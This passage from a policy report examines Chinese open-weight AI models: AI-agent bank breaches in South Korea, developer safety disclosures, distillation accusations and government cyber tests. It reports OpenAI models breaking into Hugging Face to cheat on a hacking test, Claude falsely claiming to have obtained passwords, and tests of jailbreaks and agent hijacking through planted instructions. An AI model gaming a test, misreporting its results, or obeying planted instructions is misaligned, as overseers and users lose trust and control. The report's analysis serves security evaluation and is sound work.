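The technical part is weaker. A radio on a tower carries customers' calls, and its manufacturer updates and repairs it for years, which gives the manufacturer lasting influence and sometimes access. A model on a company's own server is a file that needs no updates from its developer. It can send data out only if the software around it has a network connection and permission to use that connection. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stressed that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

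Replacing a model is also usually easier than replacing a radio. DoorDash's six-month estimate applied to a single embedded model, and the company said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Switching would be harder for Anysphere, because it would need to repeat its own training on a different base model.

Britain's testing of Huawei's products is a useful comparison. From 2010 a dedicated centre in England examined them under the supervision of British security officials. By 2018 its oversight board could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had inspected matched the code running in British networks. Open weights largely avoid that problem, since a tester and a buyer can check that their files match by comparing digital fingerprints. But nobody can yet read a model's weights line by line, as engineers can with ordinary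 code.

In Sharma's version of the comparison (*Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026), China gives the weights away, sells the products around them and profits from the resulting dependence. This fits a foreign government that buys Alibaba's cloud services along with Qwen better than it fits Airbnb.

The chairmen's own strongest point is that renamed and adapted models are hard to trace. Removing models would also achieve less than removing Huawei equipment did. Taking down a radio ended its threat to the carrier's network, but deleting one company's copy of a model does not affect the other copies.

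### The South Korean bank breaches

The chairmen cited South Korea as an early warning. Break-ins at several of the country's financial companies came to light on 30 September 2026. By 9 October, attackers had reportedly targeted at least nine banks (Reuters, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent*, Claims Journal, 2026). Jhoo (2026), in *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*, counted seven financial firms with confirmed data leaks.

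The number of people affected varied widely between banks. Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000 and Shinhan Bank about 25,000 (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 customers and Hana Bank 89. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) gave a total of at least 68,000 people. The stolen records included names, telephone numbers, incomes and loan details.

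The American security company CrowdStrike published its analysis on 7 October. It had traced the attacks to a server and then found folders that the attacker had left open to the internet. These contained settings and session records for ARTEX, a free tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with the owner's permission to check its defences. A Chinese security engineer had published ARTEX earlier in the year. It relies on an outside language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

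| Claim | Who made it, and on what basis | How firm it was in October |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers took customer data from several lenders | The lenders and South Korean authorities | Confirmed, though the totals were incomplete |
| The attacker ran ARTEX mainly with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | CrowdStrike, from files on the attacker's servers | Strong, but one company's analysis |
| AI agents took part in at least some attacks | President Lee Jae Myung and CrowdStrike | Likely |
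| The attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money | CrowdStrike, from the tool and the language of the prompts | "Moderate confidence" |
| The attacker was 26 and lived in Guangdong | Details typed into an AI session to produce a CV | Unverified |

The CV is weak evidence. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reported that the person had first entered a birth date that would have made them 19. Police were still considering whether the attacker was an individual or an organised group. They had identified 28 internet addresses connected to the attacks and found that most hid the attacker's real traces.

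The motive is also unclear. CrowdStrike found questions about where criminals sell stolen Korean data, but Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) relayed a report that the attacker had no specific plan to make money.

### Whether DeepSeek's model made the difference

DeepSeek had published V4.1-Flash that month, so criminals were using it within weeks of its release. But the case is weaker evidence about open weights than the House report's account suggests. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, an online service that passes requests to AI models for a fee. The attacker apparently didn't download the weights or run the model privately. If the reseller was forwarding requests to DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could in principle have blocked them, as the developer of a closed model could.

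The attacker supplemented DeepSeek with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker used both through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which people can connect to other companies' models. A record of someone asking "Claude" a question in Claude Code therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic's model answered it. With these alternatives, the attacker could probably have continued without DeepSeek, perhaps more slowly or at greater expense.

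Using AI at all probably made more difference than the choice of model. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said AI let one person attack many organisations in a very short time. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but the breaches at several lenders within about two weeks fit his account. The banks' defences mattered too, and better ones might have stopped the same attacker using the same model. Lee Eog-weon, who heads South Korea's financial regulator, admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

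A second campaign makes it less likely that the Korean case was a one-off. In late October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a group, which the company links to China, that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). CrowdStrike reported extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries. One operation targeted 19 American organisations, including defence and nuclear companies. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work, but by early November no government or victim had publicly confirmed its account.

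### A similar campaign with a closed model

Attackers had already done something similar with a closed American model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

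Claude's safeguards did not prevent those intrusions, so keeping the weights closed did not rule out misuse. But it did let Anthropic notice suspicious activity on its own service, close the accounts over the following ten days and warn the affected organisations. No AI company could have done this if the group had run downloaded weights on its own computers. The Korean case falls between the two, because the attacker used an open-weight model through an online service that someone else could have cut off.

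### Frequency and cause

These cases show that large American companies use Chinese models in everyday operations and that attackers have used a Chinese open-weight model in successful break-ins, but they can't establish how common either is.

Investigators are also more likely to find some kinds of misuse than others. Anthropic can look for suspicious behaviour across all use of its own service. CrowdStrike learned which models the Korean attacker used because the attacker left folders open, and the second group's server sometimes exposed its files too. A careful criminal running downloaded weights at home would leave much less to find. Known cases therefore probably understate the private use of open weights, though nobody can say by how much.

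Counting attacks would not reveal how often attackers use open-weight models without information about the attackers. The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) reported 18 suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial companies since 2024, with the attackers still unidentified in 16 of them. Any of those unidentified attackers might have used an open-weight model, a closed one or no AI.

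The Korean session records show what one attacker did with DeepSeek, but no real break-in can show what the same person would have managed with Grok alone or without AI. A laboratory can better estimate how much the model contributes by running the same tool with different models against identical practice networks and comparing how far each one gets.

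## What foreign developers do and disclose before release

A developer has a model's weights before anyone else, so it can test the model and change it before release. Outsiders learn about that testing mainly from the technical report, which describes how the developer built the model, and the model card, a shorter description on the download page. Both usually accompany a release.

Leading American developers usually publish a long safety document with a major model. It covers the model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and signs that it might escape its operators' control. Reports on open-weight models from China and France have mostly covered design, training and benchmark scores. When they discussed safety, they usually described how well the model refused harmful requests.

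| Document | Safety tests reported | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 report, May 2025 | None | None |
| Kimi K2 report, July 2025 | Automated attacks on the model's refusals | None |
| GLM-4.5 report, August 2025 | Multiple-choice questions about safety | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 paper in *Nature*, September 2025 | Refusals in several languages and under attack | None |
| Mistral Large 3 model card, December 2025 | None | None |

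Moonshot ran its own safety tests for the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). It used Promptfoo, a free tool that generates hostile prompts, to compare K2 with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Disguising a harmful request in a simple code hardly ever got a model to comply. Leading up to the request gradually over several messages worked more often on all the models.

Zhipu's GLM-4.5 scored about 90% on SafetyBench, a test in which a model picks the safe answer from a list. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because a model can pick the safe answer and still help someone who asks for something dangerous.

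DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* is the most candid of the five. The company rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and warned that further training could remove its protections. R1 did better when DeepSeek added a separate system that screened conversations, but that system does not come with the weights. DeepSeek published these results eight months after it released the model, following questions from the journal's reviewers.

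Those documents are about a year old or more, and later ones may contain more. The abstract of *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on the model that Anysphere's Composer 2 is built on, covers training methods and benchmark results but does not mention safety. *Kimi K3*, a set of independent study notes by Diogenes / Oratis on the model of that name, lists a cyber-capability evaluation among the results but does not identify who ran it. That evaluation could be the joint British and American assessment, which came out six days before the notes were last updated. On its card for K3, Nvidia marked the model's testing data and testing properties "Undisclosed".

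Developers may also test more than they publish, and unpublished results are of little use to buyers and hosts. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had privately tested its models' ability to hack and to copy themselves to other machines.

### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking skills

In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had cut hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) described this as a deliberate limit on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

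This approach suits open weights better than filters or trained refusals do, because anyone who wants a skill the model never learned has to teach it to the model. But it is hard to apply to hacking, which relies heavily on ordinary programming skill. The launch post on the Kimi website advertised major advances in coding, and UK AISI later found K3.1 Pro about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

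That result doesn't prove that the cut had no effect, since K3.1 Pro might have been even better at hacking without it. Finding out would require comparing versions of the model trained with and without the removed data, and only Moonshot can make both.

Limiting these skills also hinders defenders. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July to cheat on a hacking test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

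### Chinese safety research and company pledges

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published China's most extensive tests of AI models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. A model that crosses the yellow line needs closer attention and stronger protections, and one that crosses the red line poses a risk classed as intolerable.

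The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for seven kinds of risk. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed the one for biological and chemical weapons. The hacking result is now badly out of date, as the British tests of K3.1 Pro show.

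The laboratory's models were already available, so the tests came too late to affect their release. The monitoring platform that Concordia AI launched in November 2025 also tests models after their release. It compares Chinese, American and European models on hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight developers on safety. The best grade was a C-plus. Zhipu and DeepSeek got a D, as did the American companies Meta and xAI, and Alibaba got a D-minus. The grades depend largely on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests in private will look worse than it is.

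At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu and Mistral joined other developers in pledging to publish, by February 2025, how they would measure severe risks and when they would hold a model back. Neither met the deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments that included setting up safety teams and having people try to make the models misbehave. Breaking these pledges carries no legal penalty, so compliance depends mostly on the companies' concern for their reputations.

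### What Chinese law requires before a launch

China requires testing before many public AI services launch. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

A 2024 technical standard explains how to do the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups: prohibited political and violent content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The provider prepares three sets of questions and tests the model on samples from each.

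| Question set | Minimum size | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | Give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time |
| Questions it should refuse | 500 | Refuse at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 500 | Refuse no more than 5% |

The last set includes questions about Chinese history, culture and politics, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

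Chinese and American aims partly overlap, since both governments want models to refuse to help with terrorism. But the required Chinese tests include no capability evaluations like those of CAISI and UK AISI, so a model could pass every required test and still be very good at hacking. The 2024 standard did advise providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware or biological weapons, but set no test or pass mark for any of these.

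The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they don't appear to cover a developer that uploads weights to Hugging Face but runs no public service in China. The big developers also run chatbots in China, which they have to register. However, a registered chatbot can rely on filters that are separate from the weights, so the system that passed the Chinese tests may be safer than the weights an American company downloads.

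### Whether Beijing might restrict its best models

In July 2026, Uren relayed early reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. The Ministry of Commerce's proposed approval system would let open-source technology through automatically, so as drafted it would do little to restrict open weights.

Uren expected tighter limits eventually, because Chinese leaders value control and he doubted they would stay comfortable with companies publishing ever more capable models whose safeguards anyone can remove. But openness has commercial value. Zixuan Li, a product director at Zhipu, said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" if people were to use the company's models.

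Real export controls would give Chinese officials a power over new releases that no US agency has. Fewer of the strongest models might then reach American hosts. But the officials would judge the models by China's interests and would not have to share test results with the US government.

### The September advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published advisory AA26-251A, accusing six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to turn their own large models into cheaper ones. The agencies objected to the companies using it secretly, on a huge scale and against the American developers' terms of use.

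U.S. agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese AI companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the accusations against each company.

| Company | American models it allegedly used | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, legal work and agent skills |
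| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, GPT-4o for Kimi K2, and others | Software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agent skills for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Training data for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The companies allegedly bought access through fake accounts and resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. American developers often hide a model's full reasoning because it is valuable training material. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described prompts that got around this by asking a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had just given. SecureWorld reported that MiniMax redirected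 its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld pointed out that the agencies offered no direct evidence that the state directed them, so the advisory does not amount to accusing Beijing of running the campaigns.

SecureWorld's summary of the account connects DeepSeek's V3 and R1 with data from Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those American models came out, so the claim makes sense only for the later versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025.

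### What the companies and Beijing replied

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In July the Ministry of Commerce had denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated that statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

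Moonshot had already faced similar claims about Kimi K3 in July. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied speculation that K3 was a distilled model and credited its performance to original changes in the model's design (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Soon afterwards Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 about 15 days later, and joked that training a frontier model that fast would be a Guinness world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

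Some outside experts agreed. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the American start-up Snorkel AI, said there was not enough time to gather that much data and train a model on it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Even Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thought distillation could not explain away K3's performance.

The timing is a good argument against the idea that K3 is a copy of Fable, but a weaker one against the charge that Moonshot used some of Fable's outputs. A developer can add another model's answers near the end of training, after the slowest and most expensive stage. The agencies also accused Moonshot of using older American models since mid-2025.

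In July, researchers criticised the American claims about K3 for their lack of evidence (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The advisory supplied more detail, and on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Some unauthorised distillation very likely took place, given how specific the agencies were and how many American companies have complained. How much it contributed to the Chinese models is far less clear. The American developers have account records that could help settle this, but they compete with the Chinese companies.

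### Whether safeguards carry over

In April, Kratsios warned that distillation could remove guardrails that keep a model's outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). It matters more to testers whether the distilled model also loses the refusals that prevent dangerous uses.

A model trained by distillation could plausibly lack the safeguards of the model it learned from. In distillation, the new model (the student) learns to imitate answers that its developer collected from an older one (the teacher). If those answers are all solutions to programming and mathematics problems, the student gets better at both but sees no examples of refusing to help build a weapon. Account checks and filters that run outside the teacher do not carry over either. The developer can still add its own safety training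 afterwards.

The best direct evidence that distillation can weaken a model's existing protections comes from DeepSeek's own models. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models, made by Alibaba and Meta, on answers from R1. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) found that distilled models of this kind were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from. But R1 itself had only moderate protections, so this is weaker evidence about the effects of distilling from a carefully guarded model such as Claude.

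Kimi K3 is a less clear case. British and American testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The cause could be distillation, but it could equally be that Moonshot did little safety training of its own.

A teacher model's safeguards might also limit which skills the student learns. If Claude refuses to write an attack, its answer contains no attack for another model to copy, though that model can still learn to hack from other data or by practising on its own. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that such refusals might explain why K3 was much weaker at hacking than the American models, although less training on hacking would produce the same pattern. K3.1 Pro had largely overcome this weakness about three months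 later.

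## Government tests of the models after release

CAISI and UK AISI have published much more about the dangerous capabilities of these models than the developers have. Between September 2025 and December 2026, they reported on eight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Most of the tests measured hacking skill. Others measured how easily an outsider could make a model act against its user, what models refused to do, or how they answered questions about Chinese politics.

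### DeepSeek in September 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss has open weights. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

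According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service. The results therefore apply to the copy that an American host or buyer would run.

One test covered agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows instructions that someone has planted in material it reads, such as an email, instead of its user's instructions. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords. This was probably the most important result for a company whose agent reads customers' messages, because hosting the model privately does not prevent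 hijacking.

CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around refusals. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

The result on cost held up less well. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar results. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI compared. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

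The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did on political questions. iHLS, a security news site, reported that this test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics. CAISI used a larger set of questions and compared languages when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later. The model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A buyer that tested the model only in English would miss most of this behaviour, which could matter if its customers write in Chinese. CAISI's published results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026 did not cover political content.

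### Comparing capability across many tests

Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it, but CAISI considered it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi was roughly as good at hacking as gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
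|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |

At that point, the best Chinese open-weight model added little to the hacking ability already available for download from an American company. A month after release, it also had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

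For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined the benchmark results into a single score per model, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI jointly estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best explained all the results. It then put the abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

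| Model | Score, with 95% confidence range |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

For a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, the formula would give Opus 4.6 about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

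V4 Pro doesn't suit a single score well, because using one assumes that a model that is better at one kind of task is better at all of them. It scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hard hacking puzzles, it scored only 32% (estimated by CAISI from a subset of the puzzles) to Opus 4.6's 46%. The eight-month figure is an average over five fields and is a poor guide to any one of them.

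The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private tests, which developers cannot train on. V4 Pro did worse on some of those. CAISI's estimate is therefore more credible than DeepSeek's, but the ranges in the table cover only statistical error, not error from a poor choice of benchmarks.

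### GLM-5.2

Zhipu published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, overall and in hacking. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Newer American models were well ahead (scores below, in percentages with standard errors).

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
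|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives partial credit through 16 milestones, from triggering a crash to taking full control. The score is the share of all milestones reached, so GLM-5.2's 21.4% does not mean that the model wrote working attacks for a fifth of the vulnerabilities.

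GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, planted in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. It then ran a program that kept devising new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models. This harder test covered only one attacker's goal and one place to plant the instructions, so it is weak evidence about hijacking in general.

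Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended heavily on how the request looked. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking questions, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve writing real exploits without any stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI graded those answers for detail but not for accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much they would help someone build a weapon.

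### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, after Moonshot began selling access to the model but before it published the weights. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the testers did not name. K3 did not reach full control on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable American models did so on an average of 20.

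The laboratories also ran K3 on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. NIST reported that K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

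How far K3 trails on ExploitBench depends on which American models it is compared with. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, dated two weeks earlier, Opus 4.8 scored 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. An average of 76% must therefore include considerably stronger models, unless the setup had changed a lot. It had changed a little, since GLM-5.2's own score went from 21% to 24%. K3 was only slightly behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released to the public. The strongest models are the right comparison for measuring how far China trails the United States. But to find out what K3's release would add to what criminals could already use, it makes more sense to compare it with models that anyone could buy, with their safeguards on.

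The testers had turned off the American developers' external safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so ordinary customers would have gotten less help with hacking from these models than the testers did. K3's safeguards did not interfere with the tests.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026

Three months after K3, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which Franzen described as K3 with further training. On 8 December, UK AISI published a comparison of K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gave these details of the ranges and results.

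| Range | Network and starting point | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Small company with basic protections, including antivirus; the attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 completed; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 completed; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines and reduced privileges; the attacker starts outside without a password | 1 of 10 completed | None completed; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
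| Zero Energy | No planted weakness, and a security review had found no known way in | 0 of 12 completed | 0 of 12 completed |

These numbers are too small to rank the two models. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate on Doing Life is about 7% to 65% for Kimi and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. Kimi can complete such attacks, however, since it did so four times. The two models tied on Zero Energy only because both failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into that network, as Martin reported.

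The widely quoted $42 is the cost of running one successful attack, excluding failed attempts. Kimi needed about three attempts for each success on Doing Life and about ten on the advanced version. If a failed attempt costs about as much as a successful one, each success would cost around $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version, still far less than hiring a skilled person for several days.

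K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and UK AISI did not have to modify or jailbreak it. UK AISI used the model through an online service instead of running the weights itself. A private copy would run without a service's filters, so it would be unlikely to refuse more.

Neither of the Doing Life networks had staff watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. A security team might have noticed Kimi long before step 20, although the Korean bank breaches showed that some real companies are poorly defended. The designers had also planted a route in each network. The test covered only networks on a company's own premises, without cloud services, and did not measure how well Kimi writes new exploits, the skill in which K3 had done worst.

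### How UK AISI estimates the lag

UK AISI estimates how far an open-weight model trails closed models by finding a closed model that does about as well on the same tests and counting the months between their releases. It did this for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, using two kinds of test, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

The narrow test had 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of encryption. Of these, 18 were suited to someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner with several years' experience, and 8 to an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier.

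The longer test was The Last Ones, with ten runs per model and a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. These two comparisons produced the estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag. Internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had produced an estimate of six to ten months.

The range describes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier of hacking ability. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind across all fields. A model's lag therefore depends on the test, and a single figure for "Chinese AI" or "open weights" means little without the test it came from.

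UK AISI treated the cyber range as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it had fewer ranges than tasks. Also, a model that stalls on a range may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

In July the laboratory warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that at least one has. Moonshot launched it about four and a half months after Mythos 5 and published the weights about five months after Mythos 5, and UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". That conclusion depends on Mythos 5 being the first closed model to reach that level. If Mythos Preview, tested in April, would have done equally well on the new ranges, the lag would be around six months.

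Even if open-weight models stay the same length of time behind closed ones, the danger can grow because the skills they gain are more advanced. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027, but its forecast doesn't include the month or which developer will catch up first.

### How long the models were public before the results

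The table compares the release dates with the dates on which CAISI or UK AISI published results.

| Model | First offered | Weights public | Results public | How long the weights had been public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | Same day | 30 September 2025 | 253 days |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About four months |
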